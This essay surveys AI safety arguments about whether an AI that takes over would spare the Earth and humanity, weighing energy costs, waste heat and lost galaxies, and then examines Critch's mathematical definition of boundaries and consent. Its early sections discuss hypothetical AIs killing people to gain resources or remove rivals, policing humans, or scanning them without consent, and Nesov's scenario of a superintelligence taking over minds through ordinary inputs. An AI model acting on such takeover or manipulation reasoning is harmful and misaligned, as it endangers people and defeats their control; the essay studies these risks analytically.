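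The Earth is worth more as matter than for the sunlight it receives. The essay *On Eating the Sun* predicts that AIs will turn most of the Sun into machines within 10,000 years. It values things by their mass, because the energy locked up in mass limits how much a computer can calculate and remember. By that measure the Earth is worth about three millionths of the Sun, which is more than 6,000 times its share of the sunlight.

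An AI wouldn't need that matter for a while, though. Half of Mercury is enough for the swarm. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) estimates that a trillion 50-tonne probes, at least a hundred for each galaxy within reach, would together have only the mass of a large asteroid. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the AI starts out on Earth. It could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn the matter around it into probes at once, whereas it would have to reach Mercury before it could use any matter there.

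### Heat and delay

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano thinks an AI is more likely to ruin the Earth with the by-products of rapid industrial growth than with a Dyson swarm. One by-product is heat, since nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, whatever its source. Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that people's present energy use adds only about 0.04 watts per square metre. But they find that if energy use grew by about 1% a year, the waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years.

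By Drescher's calculation, waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth would warm it by about 0.7°C. That is nearly a hundred times the energy people use now. At 1% growth a year, energy use would take about 460 years to reach that level. An AI economy might grow much faster. If it doubled every year, it would reach that level in less than seven years and use a hundred times that amount seven years later.

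To spare the Earth, the AI has to move its heavy industry into space early, or grow more slowly until it can. Either way it loses time, and because the universe's expansion is accelerating, some galaxies pass permanently out of reach every year. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* puts the loss at around one galaxy a year. Armstrong and Sandberg count about 4 billion galaxies that probes could reach at 99% of the speed of light. On these figures, the AI loses about one part in 4 billion of everything it could ever have if it is delayed by a year, and about one part in 50 billion if it is delayed by a month.

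Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year. He estimates that killing everyone could increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He thinks the delay would be more like hours or days if AI progresses as fast as Soares and Yudkowsky expect, which he finds implausible.

Greenblatt gives similar figures in his notes for Redwood Research. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving the Earth as well would take more, but he still expects it to use less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. He thinks the AI would probably lose more from the delay than from anything else.

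Neither of them modelled the delay, so these are guesses about how an industrial explosion would go. But they could be badly wrong and the share would still be small. If sparing the Earth delayed the AI by the full 31 years that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for taking Mercury apart, it would lose perhaps 31 galaxies out of 4 billion, less than one part in 100 million. Still, 31 galaxies is a lot for an AI to give up for creatures it doesn't care about.

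### Making humans no threat

Soares thinks an AI would find it much easier to kill humans than to monitor them closely enough to stop them building a rival to it. Christiano doubts that this difference matters to a very powerful AI. He argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it well below one in a billion. Carl Shulman, who mostly agrees with Christiano's reply, adds that the AI could run several superintelligent police officers for each human using little energy compared with what the human's body needs.

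A ban on building AIs, enforced by police like these, would interfere with people, though far less than killing them would. A weak AI also couldn't enforce one. Greenblatt guesses that even if industrial expansion doesn't wipe humanity out, the takeover would kill about a quarter of people in expectation, because killing may help an AI win or keep power. A very slight wish to keep humans alive would do little to change that, since sparing them would risk everything the AI hoped to gain.

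Killing people also has drawbacks for an AI. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that people would fight hard if they found out that an AI meant to take them apart for their atoms, and that other AIs might stop trusting it. The commenter thinks the atoms are worth so little that even a small drawback could outweigh them. Another commenter replied that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before anybody could resist. The first commenter expects such technology to arrive gradually enough for people to prepare defences.

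### Cheaper ways to keep people alive

An AI willing to devote a small share of its resources to humans might not use that share to leave them alone. Suppose it devotes a trillionth of the Sun's output to them, as Soares's pico-pseudokind AI would if it had only one star. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a trillionth of that is 380 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts).

| | Power | Share of the Sun's output |
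|---|---|---|
| Energy to run 8 billion human bodies | 0.8 TW | 2 parts in a quadrillion |
| Present human energy use | about 20 TW | 5 parts in 100 trillion |
| A trillionth of the Sun's output | 380 TW | 1 part in a trillion |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 170,000 TW | 4.5 parts in 10 billion |

A trillionth of the Sun's output, about 380 TW, is roughly twenty times the power humanity uses now, but only about 1/450 of the sunlight the Earth receives. People with that much power would be very rich in energy by today's standards, but the Earth would freeze if it received nothing else.

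Most of the Earth's sunlight falls on sea, ice, desert and forest, and people eat very little of what it grows. An AI that moved everyone into closed habitats could keep them alive without most of that sunlight. Even if its lamps and crops turned only 1% of the power they used into food, feeding 8 billion people would take 80 TW, well within the budget. Running scans of people's brains instead could take less power, and storing the scans without running them would take almost none.

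Greenblatt ranks the options in the same order, and thinks keeping people only as uploads (brain scans that run as software) might take more like a trillionth of the AI's resources. He measures these shares against everything AIs could eventually reach and includes losses from delay, so they don't convert directly into watts.

Building a habitat has costs that the table leaves out. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI that would pay a dollar for your survival. Air is free now, but in an economy that is quickly taking the Earth apart, oxygen, food and shelter are expensive products that a dollar won't cover.

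If habitats and scans would still take less energy, then leaving humans alone is the least demanding form of kindness only in some respects. The AI has to do very little for people and know very little about what they want. But it also has to leave them all of Earth's sunlight, which may use more energy than any other way of keeping them alive. Giving humanity twenty times its present energy supply would take less than a four-hundredth of the energy in that sunlight. In this case, helping people takes less energy than not harming them, the opposite of what people usually expect.

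So an AI that cared slightly about human survival, and wanted to spend as few resources as possible on it, would have a reason to scan everybody and use the Earth for something else. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines a future superintelligence telling humanity that keeping the Earth as people want it would be the most wasteful way to preserve it, and that it plans to run simulations of 1999 instead. An AI would leave people alone only if it also minded taking them out of their homes, or scanning them without their consent, enough to give up the resources it would gain by doing so.

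### A small price and a reason to pay it

Christiano thinks sparing humans would take so few resources that even a tiny preference about humans, for or against, would matter more to the AI than what it could gain by killing them. For him, the question is then whether the AI has such a preference. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the resources needed would be negligible, but they don't find that reassuring. Most people could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones at home or put out sugar for the nearest anthill, but few people do either. They argue that an AI would use 800 gigawatts to keep humans alive only if it cared more about that, or its consequences, than about anything else it could do with the power.

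A little algebra shows where the two sides part. Suppose the AI has resources R and is willing to spend a share s of them on sparing the Earth, which costs c. It spares the Earth if

sR > c.

If s is zero, the AI won't spare the Earth no matter how many resources it has, which is Yudkowsky's point about Arnault. If s is even slightly above zero and c is fixed, the AI will spare the Earth once it has enough resources. If s is a trillionth, the AI would need to control the output of about 450 stars like the Sun before it would leave the Earth its daylight.

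But an AI that cared about humans might not set aside a fixed share of its wealth for them. It might instead value humanity's survival at a fixed amount, say as much as it values one asteroid, even if it owned a galaxy. If it also wanted as much of everything else as it could get, growing richer would never make it more generous. People who point to the size of the universe assume that an AI's generosity grows with its wealth, and calculations about sunlight and galaxies can't show whether that is true.

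Greenblatt also worries that AIs might want humans to live but never get around to arranging it. People and organisations almost never manage to act on their very smallest priorities, because even looking into them takes effort. He thinks AIs running a vast industrial expansion might be better at this, and that such a failure is unlikely, though plausible. Why an AI would want humans to live is a separate question. The wish might come from its training or from the hope of trading with others who care about humans.

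### Early and late

The most dangerous period for humans is probably when the AI still has few resources. An AI that has just taken over might have all the world's power plants but no stars. A trillionth of its resources would then be the $100 a year that Christiano mentioned, which wouldn't protect very much. A patient AI could base its decision on the stars it expected to own later, but delay would lose it some of those stars. If each year of delay loses it one galaxy out of 4 billion, an AI willing to give up a trillionth of them would accept a delay of about a day and a half. One willing to give up a billionth would accept about four years. So if sparing the Earth takes a month, a pico-pseudokind AI won't do it, while an AI that is a thousand times kinder easily will.

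Sparing the Earth early on would require a larger sacrifice if AIs were competing with each other. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Going a few days faster gains AIs almost nothing as a group, but it could give one of them a much larger share of the total. An AI that slowed down to spare the Earth might therefore lose everything it could have won, rather than one part in 50 billion.

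Impatience could have the same effect. Greenblatt is considering AIs that would lose much more than a millionth of what they value by waiting a month. He notes that such AIs might also be less inclined to take over and more willing to make deals with humans. He puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large part of humanity at about 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at about 15%. These figures allow for a roughly 30% chance that the AIs care much more about human survival, enough to devote over a thousandth of their resources to it. Nearly all of this depends on his judgement of what such AIs would want, because the physics only shows how much they would give up by sparing the Earth.

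*On Eating the Sun* draws a similar contrast. AIs that coordinated might be somewhat "environmentalist" about decisions they couldn't easily reverse, whereas competing AIs would have a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines quickly. The essay predicts that both kinds would eventually use up the Sun, since even the careful ones could convert their machines into something else later, but that wouldn't bring back the people who had died without sunlight.

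In Drescher's model, the Earth keeps almost all its daylight until the swarm is nearly finished, and by then the AI has an enormous supply of power. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a complete swarm could launch fusion-powered probes toward every galaxy within their range in about six hours, if each had to deliver only 30 grams of self-copying machinery. Leaving the Earth its share of the light would lengthen the launch by about ten millionths of a second. Once the probes arrived, the Sun would be one of billions of billions of stars available to the AI, and even a slight regard for humans could be reason enough to leave it shining on them. But long before then, the AI might have boiled the oceans to cool its first computers.

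## Can a boundary, and its violation, be defined mathematically?

An AI willing to leave humans alone would still need to know what counts as doing so. Richens and colleagues' formula for harm requires a default and the victim's preferences. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch (2022) tries to avoid both by defining a living thing's boundary using only probability and causation. An AI could then, in principle, find the boundary without knowing what the living thing wants. He thinks this could also give boundaries a special role in bargaining, since different parties can check whether one is intact.

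### Four parts and four missing arrows

Critch starts with the complete state of the world at one moment, down to the last detail. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one, which makes the world what mathematicians call a Markov chain. He then divides each state into four parts:

- V, the "viscera", is the interior of the living system, such as a person's organs and thoughts.
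- A, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the interior mainly controls, such as a moving hand.
- P, the passive boundary, is the part that the surroundings mainly control, such as the light falling on the retina.
- E, the environment, is everything else.

Together the four parts include everything exactly once. They needn't be separate regions of space, though it helps to picture them that way.

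These parts can influence each other in many ways from one moment to the next, but a perfect boundary rules out four direct influences. The environment doesn't directly affect the next state of the interior or the active boundary, and the interior doesn't directly affect the next state of the environment or the passive boundary. For example, a shout moves the eardrum before it affects the brain, and the brain has to move the tongue before anyone hears a reply.

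Statisticians call a set of variables that separates two others like this a Markov blanket. If you know the state of the blanket, you can't learn anything more about one side by observing the other. Critch calls his version an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is approximate because real boundaries leak a little, and directed because influence goes out through A and comes in through P.

A wall could meet these conditions too, so he adds that the boundary and the interior must together make decisions that keep the arrangement going. He represents this with a decision rule that takes V, A and P as inputs and gives the probabilities of the next V and A. The rule might describe somebody who updates their beliefs and then picks an action that seems good enough. Since E is not an input, the rule can describe the person perfectly only if nothing bypasses the boundary.

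### Measuring a leak in bits

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. If two fair coins always match, their mutual information is one bit, and if they are independent, it is zero. Conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), measures how much learning Y reduces your uncertainty about X when you already know Z.

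Critch uses it to define "infiltration". With a prime marking the next moment,

infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P).

Suppose you already know everything about a person's interior, actions and perceptions. Infiltration is how much better you could predict their next interior state and actions if you also knew what was going on outside. The mirror image is

exfiltration = I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E),

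which is how much a person's inner state would help you predict the world if you already knew everything outside it. Low exfiltration is a kind of privacy. Critch combines the values from all moments, for instance by taking the average or the maximum, and a boundary is perfect if both totals are zero.

Suppose a woman is in a cabin. Each minute it is either raining or dry outside, with equal probability and regardless of the minute before. The window shows the weather a minute late, and she takes another minute to notice it. What the window shows now is enough to predict what she will believe a minute from now, and also knowing the present weather doesn't improve the prediction. Infiltration is therefore 0 bits, although she learns one bit about the weather every minute.

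Now suppose the roof has a crack. In one minute out of ten, at random, the present weather reaches her through the crack and overrides what she saw in the window. If the window shows dry weather, she will believe it is raining only if the crack is active and it is raining. The chance of that is 5%, so the uncertainty about her belief is 0.286 bits. If you also know the present weather, the chance is 0% when it's dry and 10% when it's raining, and the average uncertainty falls to 0.234 bits. The numbers are the same if the window shows rain. Infiltration is the difference, about 0.05 bits a minute. It would be 1 bit a minute if the crack were always active.

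Infiltration would drop back to zero if you counted the crack as one of her senses, because P would then include whatever came through it. The length of a moment also matters, though Critch says he doesn't think it is crucial at this stage. Suppose a person's passive boundary is the outer two millimetres of the body. A bullet moving at 1,000 metres per second crosses it in two microseconds. If moments are longer than that, the bullet can get from outside to inside in a single step, which is infiltration. If they are much shorter, the bullet is in the skin for several steps, and P already includes it before it reaches anything vital. Even light takes about seven picoseconds to cross two millimetres. With moments shorter than that, nothing outside could directly affect the interior, so no act would count as infiltration.

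Measures of this type can also miss a cause completely. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) finds that transfer entropy, a close relative of infiltration, can be 0 bits where the causal effect should clearly count as 1 bit. For example, if an implant switches someone's mood between happy and sad every minute, you can predict the next mood from the present one without looking at the implant. Infiltration is therefore zero, even though the implant has total control. *Information Flows?* (2015) shows that such measures sometimes also overstate how much information flows from one thing to another.

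One could instead measure the effect of deliberately changing the suspected cause. That would expose the implant, but somebody would have to choose which changes to compare, much like choosing a default in the formula for harm.

Critch's measure resembles an older idea called informational closure, which *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) credits to Bertschinger and colleagues (2006). Loosely, a system is closed if you can describe it without mentioning its environment. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) measures departures from closure with I(S′; E | S), where S is the whole system. By that measure, someone who looks out of a window becomes less closed. Critch leaves the next perception out of his formula, so seeing and hearing don't count as infiltration.

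### Crossing and violating

Chris Lakin has proposed defining a boundary violation as infiltration. But living things also open their boundaries on purpose, which Critch wants to allow for. In his example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, exchange DNA. If Alex opens up in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep working, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, then Alex's DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. A crossing is a violation when it bypasses the system's way of deciding what to let in.

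Critch connects this with respect for autonomy. He cites the Belmont Report, an American document on the ethics of research on human subjects, as one of the most direct statements of how science, a highly intelligent non-human institution, should treat people.

Lakin later discussed the idea with David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who wants to use boundaries in a plan for safe AI. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad describes a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An AI that protected boundaries overzealously would stop the knife from breaking the skin, and the patient could do nothing about it. Davidad would therefore prefer "boundary protocols", which would let people agree to open their boundaries. He thinks Critch's full vision of these would be strictly better than plain boundaries if it worked, but he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

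A mathematical definition would have to cover awkward cases. One commenter on the dialogue asks which toxins you can feed someone, and how much, before you violate their boundary. Breathing out carbon dioxide near them is presumably fine, as is a little alcohol, but it is hard to think of one rule that covers everything. A commenter on Critch's post points out that babies acquire boundaries gradually and that some dying people lose them over years. Two people locked in a tiny closet may have no personal space to respect.

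Consent is hard to define even when the person is a healthy adult. If the surgeon lies about the tumour, the patient's decision rule still works as usual and leads the patient to agree, so the operation looks like the exchange between Alex and Bailey. The definition would need a further rule about honesty to count the operation as a violation. A ban on false statements might be enough for surgeons, but a superintelligence might be able to get anyone to agree to anything by choosing which true statements to make.

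### Harms without infiltration

Suppose somebody poisons a woman's soup. She lifts the spoon and the soup touches her lips, so the poison gets inside her through her own actions and her passive boundary. There is therefore no infiltration, just as there is none when she eats ordinary soup.

Infiltration is also zero if an AI takes all the food and the woman starves, because someone who knew her interior and perceptions in full could predict each step of her decline without looking outside. So infiltration doesn't distinguish Foot's two cases, sending people poisoned food and letting them starve. It is also zero for a cancer that starts inside the body and for people who freeze after an AI blocks the Sun.

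Critch has a partial answer, because his definition of a living system requires more than low infiltration. The decision rule must also keep describing the system well over time, so the system's choices must preserve it. A matching rule for the surroundings works well over time only if they are hospitable enough. A woman who has died of poison or hunger no longer follows her decision rule, so both deaths count as failures.

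But her death from old age would count as a failure too. An AI told to keep people's decision rules going would have to feed them and probably cure them, which is much more than leaving them alone. To distinguish murder from death by old age, the AI would again need a way to tell which failures it had caused.

Critch also doesn't say which functions qualify as decision rules, though he gives examples. If any function of V, A and P qualifies, then a poisoned body also follows a decision rule, which is the chemistry of poisoning. The definition therefore depends on limiting the rules to functions that look like decisions.

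Persuasion is even harder to rule out, because the victim may stay alive and keep making decisions. In a LessWrong discussion of Lakin's proposal, Vladimir Nesov argued that knowing an attacker can reach you only through your ordinary inputs doesn't help very much, because a superintelligence may be able to take over your mind through those inputs alone.

Nesov thinks the attack might not look like a message. People build mental models of their surroundings to understand them. If a superintelligence has shaped those surroundings, the model might contain something harmful that takes over from the inside, like malicious software the victims wrote themselves. He grants that this would be more the victims' own fault. But he thinks humans don't understand their minds well enough to rule out such weaknesses, and that the only responsible thing might be "to go completely blind for a very long time".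 They could live inside a computation that received no input until they had matured enough to handle some, though someone outside would still have to keep it running.

Nobody knows how easily a superintelligence could take over a human mind, and Nesov may be too pessimistic. But the problem arises even with ordinary propaganda, which a rule against infiltration would also permit because it comes in through the eyes and ears.

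A rule against exfiltration wouldn't do much to protect people from manipulation either, since an AI can learn a lot about them from what they say and do. In his dialogue with davidad, Lakin suggests that other agents are sovereign from your point of view only to the extent that you lack information about their internal state. If you had a detailed scan of someone's brain and could simulate it, he thinks, the idea of a boundary would no longer hold. A superintelligence might come close to simulating a person without a scan.

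### A grasshopper and a clock

In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), Abram Demski presents an objection he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a model of the world has one variable for each small region of space at each moment, and a grasshopper may hop left or right depending on what it sees. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, so it can't depend on which way the grasshopper goes. A blanket around both possible paths also contains empty air, while a blanket around only the places where the grasshopper is certain to be no longer contains it after the first hop. The same problem arises for almost anything one would call an agent, since agents move in response to their surroundings.

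John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that the variables don't have to be fixed regions of space. One could be the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the grasshopper is. Demski accepted this and added a note to his post saying that the argument relied on an unnecessary assumption. He still thinks the reply creates a problem, because Critch needs causes and effects to talk about inputs and outputs, and it is unclear how to recover them if the variables no longer come from a causal model of the physical world.

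To track the temperature of a grasshopper's skin, an AI would also need to know what a grasshopper is. Demski made a similar point in the original post, that you don't need a Markov blanket to find yourself if your model already has a part labelled "you". This is a problem for anyone who hoped to pick out humans with mathematics alone. It matters less for a superintelligence, which could presumably recognise a human anyway.

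Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, have since built an algorithm that detects moving boundaries. It labels each small element of a system as part of an object, its boundary or its environment, and the labels can change over time. They trained it on 200 simulated flames burning along a fuse. It usually labelled the flame as the object, but sometimes it labelled the burned stretch behind the flame instead. When one flame that it had labelled as the object went out, the object disappeared.

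A system can have exponentially many blankets, so Beck and Ramstead needed an extra principle to choose among them. They pick the blanket that gives the simplest description of the whole system. This is sensible in physics, but the simplest description of a city might treat a whole household, or a person and their phone, as one object.

Scott Garrabrant, who works on agents and their environments, called Critch's post his favourite thing he had read on LessWrong in the last year, but he thought its treatment of time was wrong. He objects to models in which a thing persists along a single line of time, because he thinks time, like a boundary, is mostly about some things screening off others. Davidad agrees that one clock for the whole world is "clearly inadequate" and would rather specify only which events can causally precede which others. With a universal clock, someone has to decide how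 long a tick lasts, which is a problem in the bullet example.

Garrabrant also doubts that the boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts, because both sides, or neither, may control some of it. Critch suggests using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result, to assign each feature of the boundary to whichever side had more control over it. Garrabrant replies that this defines a division, but not necessarily a natural one. He would consider letting the two parts overlap.

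Direct influence on the active boundary counts as infiltration, while influence on the passive boundary counts as perception. If an AI occasionally jerks someone's arm, the person still mainly controls the arm, so the jerks are infiltration. If the AI controls the arm nearly all the time, the arm belongs to the passive boundary, and the person only perceives its movements.

### Whose map?

Markov blankets are best known outside AI safety from the work of neuroscientist Karl Friston. His free energy principle describes living things as systems that persist by minimising a quantity related to surprise. Critch reached a similar picture independently but rejects the idea that organisms minimise anything so specific.

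In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that Friston's followers confuse a feature of a statistical model with a real boundary in the world, such as a cell membrane. They call the first a "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the second a "Friston blanket". The mathematics supports the first, but they think inferring the second from it requires extra assumptions.

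Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor testing a patient's knee reflex. Either a tap from the hammer or a command from the patient's brain can make neurons in the patient's spine fire. If you treat the brain's command as the interior, the usual method for finding a Markov blanket includes whatever the interior affects, as well as the other causes of those effects. The blanket therefore contains both the neurons and the hammer, although no one would call the hammer part of the patient's boundary. They conclude that you have to decide what is inside before you can find the blanket, and that the blanket's location depends partly on how you chose to model the system.

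Critch avoids some of this because he works with complete states of the world rather than a simplified model, and a hammer would be part of the environment from the start. But somebody still has to decide that the hammer belongs to the environment. A commentator on the paper by Bruineberg and colleagues replied that a theory of agents shouldn't be expected to produce a single boundary, and that the extra assumptions needn't be arbitrary. This may be enough for biologists, who can choose the boundary that suits their question, but it would be less reassuring if an AI were choosing, particularly one with a stake in the choice.

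Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, found two further faults in the usual definition. The definition compares the inside and the outside at the same moment, so it can't show which way influence runs. It also rules out old memories, because if you remember a tree that is still standing, your mind and the world share information that may be nowhere in your present senses or actions. Critch's formula avoids this problem because it compares one moment with the next and takes the present interior as known.

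Rosas and colleagues propose a blanket made of the information in each side's past that helps predict the other side's future. They prove that such a blanket exists for any division of a system into two parts, though it describes some divisions poorly. This makes blankets easier to find but less informative, since even the left and right halves of a person have one between them.

### Looking for boundaries in data

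In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested how well the edges of lifelike objects separate inside from outside. He simulated two chemicals that react and spread, forming spots that feed, grow, divide and die. He recorded 96,315 observations of the spots in one long run. Knowing the concentration inside a spot gave about 0.11 bits of information about the concentration just outside. If the flow of chemicals across the edge were a Markov blanket, taking it into account would bring this information close to zero. Instead, the information rose to about 0.19 bits. The flow depends on the concentrations on both sides, so if you know the flow, learning about one side tells you more about the other.

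Accounting for the chemicals at the edge itself reduced the link by only about a fifth. A band around the spot, about as thick as the spot's radius, removed nearly all of it. But when Pearson drew circles where there were no spots, a thinner band was enough to separate the inside of the circle from what lay beyond the band. He concludes that the separation comes from the way chemicals spread and is not specific to the spots.

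Pearson compared the inside and the outside at the same moment, so he did not measure infiltration in Critch's sense. His result still suggests that an AI looking only for statistical separation might find it around patches of empty air as well as people. To distinguish the two, the AI would have to use Critch's requirement that a living system make decisions that preserve it, which is the least precise part of his definition. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, treats separation as a matter of degree, giving each point in space a value between 0 for full coupling and 1 for full separation. That suits leaky boundaries better, but someone would still have to decide how much separation is enough and which separated things matter.

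*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Gunnar Zarncke, 2025) presents a program that looks for agents in unlabelled data. It groups variables that share information, then checks whether each group has a boundary that leaks less than some small amount. In tests on simulated machines in a shared environment, the program quickly merged the machines into a single agent when they shared resources or otherwise interacted. It would also count several solar panels as one agent if they all responded to the Sun in the same way.

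People interact constantly, so a search for the tightest boundary could easily merge them with each other or with an AI. *The Information Theory of Individuality* shows that a system can become more closed by absorbing part of its environment, and that its autonomy, on the measures used there, never falls as it grows. If an AI ran the whole economy, the tightest boundary might surround humanity and the AI together, in which case nothing the AI did to people would cross it.

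Zarncke says his method doesn't yet find agents in real-world data. It needs a great many samples, and it fails without detailed enough observations of the agents, particularly of their insides. He notes that nobody can look inside humans that way. An AI would have the same difficulty measuring infiltration exactly, because V in Critch's formula is a person's complete inner state, so the AI would have to read the person's mind to check that it was leaving it alone.

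## Is respect for boundaries easier to get into an AI than care for human welfare?

Neither boundaries nor human welfare has a complete mathematical definition. People can respect each other's boundaries without one, and an AI might learn to do so from examples. Nesov, Critch and davidad have each given a reason to think this would be easier than getting an AI to care how people's lives go.

### A limit on the AI's plans

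In comments on LessWrong, Nesov distinguishes between valuing people and valuing their continued survival and growth under their own direction. An AI that valued people might want more of them, or want to change them to have more of whatever it liked. Nesov would rather have an AI that respects the people who already exist because they exist, whether or not it likes them or where they are heading. He thinks of this respect as a constraint, like Nozick's side constraints, not a goal. Such an AI could leave aliens alone without having to give them the universe. It would also keep its megaprojects from trampling on humans, even if it didn't value them much.

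An AI that cares about welfare picks the plan x with the highest W(x), where W measures how well people's lives go. A constrained AI picks the plan with the highest G(x), where G can be almost any goal, but it may only choose from a permitted set of plans. Developers of the first AI have to get W right even for strange futures that nobody has imagined, because the AI will look for whichever future scores highest. If they forget to include friendship, the AI might replace everyone's friends with something that scores slightly better. Developers of the constrained AI only have to sort plans into permitted and forbidden. They can safely forbid far more plans than necessary, but the AI may find a terrible plan that they forgot to forbid.

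Nesov thinks the constraint is a larger target than human values as a whole, and so easier to hit. He accepts that such an AI would waste most of what the universe could offer people, but it might protect humanity from less restrained AIs while people took their time designing something better. A reader asked why he didn't aim for coherent extrapolated volition, since wiser versions of ourselves would presumably want to leave others alone too. Nesov replied that they probably would, but that you can get that one part without working out everything they would want. Another reader suggested corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, as an even easier target. Nesov sees the two as complementary, because respect for boundaries would limit the damage if developers got corrigibility or the AI's values slightly wrong.

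The idea is still rough. One participant in the thread had read all of Critch's posts on boundaries and was still confused. Another thought it unfair to demand rigour here, since nobody has a rigorous account of any human value system that works.

An AI also won't necessarily pick up a rule in training just because the rule is short. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that current AIs have to understand concepts like helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early, which makes their motivations more likely to form around those concepts. This is encouraging for getting AIs to respect boundaries, but AIs learn about kindness and welfare in the same way, so it doesn't show that respect for boundaries is easier to instill.

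### Somewhere to walk away to

If very different minds tend to respect boundaries anyway, developers have less to do. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) looks for a reason they might, starting from a gap in bargaining theory.

Many bargaining theories predict a deal from each side's fallback, which is what that side gets if the talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution, for example, picks the deal that maximises

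(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u is what each side gets from the deal and d is its fallback. If two people who care only about money are dividing $100, and both get nothing without a deal, the solution gives them $50 each. If one of them could get $40 elsewhere, it gives that person $70 and the other $30.

Fallbacks can change, though. Someone who makes a serious threat during a business negotiation may be arrested instead of going home. If I can burn your house down while we talk, you can't count on having a home to return to. Critch argues that a fallback is only stable if something protects it, and that for many people, home is that protected place. Social norms like "mind your own business" give everyone the option to "go home and do your own thing".

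To find the fallback in a new situation, Critch first asks whether a strong physical boundary already separates the parties. If not, he looks for a social convention that might protect one. If there is none, he asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew what position each would be in. He thinks whether AI will cause human extinction is very much a question of whether such boundaries hold, around bodies and minds as well as territories.

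A superintelligence could get through skin and walls, and it could ignore any convention that people couldn't enforce. That leaves the hypothetical agreement, which protects people only if the AI cares about what it would have agreed to. Critch presents all this as ideas for research, not as proof that an AI would care.

*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbitrary coordination norms* offers a more practical reason for minds to converge. Some poker players test how others react to "angle shooting", such as pretending to match a bet without putting in the full amount. Honest players leave tables that tolerate this. The post compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat.

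Suppose two players get 3 points each in every round in which they respect each other's boundaries, and 1 point each if neither does. A player who violates a respectful partner's boundary gets 5, but the partner never cooperates again. If the chance of another round is p, a player can expect a total of 3/(1 − p) points from respecting boundaries and 5 + p/(1 − p) from violating them. Respect earns more points if p is more than one half. But if the victim can neither retaliate nor leave, the violator gets 5 points in every round instead of 3, so respect never earns more. Humans could do neither if a superintelligence controlled the Earth, so the game gives it a reason to respect other powerful AIs but not people.

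In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch considers how minds that may never meet could agree. If two friends lose each other in a strange city, both might go to the main station because each expects the other to go there. Game theorists call such a meeting place a Schelling point. Critch imagines a very diverse population of intelligent beings trying to give the same answer to a moral question. They know only the question and the pressures of survival and growth that shape successful civilisations. If they would all answer that stealing is bad, that is a fact about this coordination game, and Critch does not treat it as a direct moral verdict.

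One commenter on the essay thinks a civilisation that is happy to steal from outsiders would object that the question combines two things. Its members would readily agree that stealing from each other is bad and that stealing from outsiders is good. Another commenter suspects that stealing seems so obviously wrong only because of how humans happen to live now. The first objection is more worrying for people who hope an AI would leave them alone, because the AI might treat them as outsiders.

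### Enough for survival

In plans published in 2022 and 2023, Davidad made an argument that doesn't depend on what AIs would agree to. His "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions) is that people could write down a set of conditions they understand, that an AI could in practice meet them all, and that humanity would then very probably survive. Each possible future would get a score of zero or below on every condition, with zero the best, and the AI would have to keep every score close to zero. He compares this to protecting your hearing. You don't need to understand music to know that your ears are safe below 80 decibels.

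He hoped work on boundaries would supply the conditions. He thinks there is a vast moral gap between "don't kill everyone" and everything a wiser humanity would endorse, with room for a property that is demanding enough to keep people alive but simple enough to define. This property would leave out a lot. His AI probably couldn't stop people dying of cancer, because cancer grows inside a person's boundary, but it could protect them from violence and pandemics. He might add a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. He also hoped the conditions would only have to work for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution.

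The comparison with hearing makes the problem look easier than it is. A meter can measure loudness, the main danger to most people's ears. But a limit on loudness doesn't prevent someone from puncturing an eardrum with a needle, and an AI whose goals conflicted with the conditions would look for gaps like this one. Davidad's examples also go beyond restraint, since stopping violence means interfering with the attackers.

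By 2026 davidad had become much more optimistic about AI systems themselves. In a dialogue with Vals, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he says that AIs are probably "in the right basin", meaning that if they keep developing as they are, partly by improving themselves, they will probably become systems that could end the most dangerous period in a broadly acceptable way. He puts the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he still considers unacceptable.

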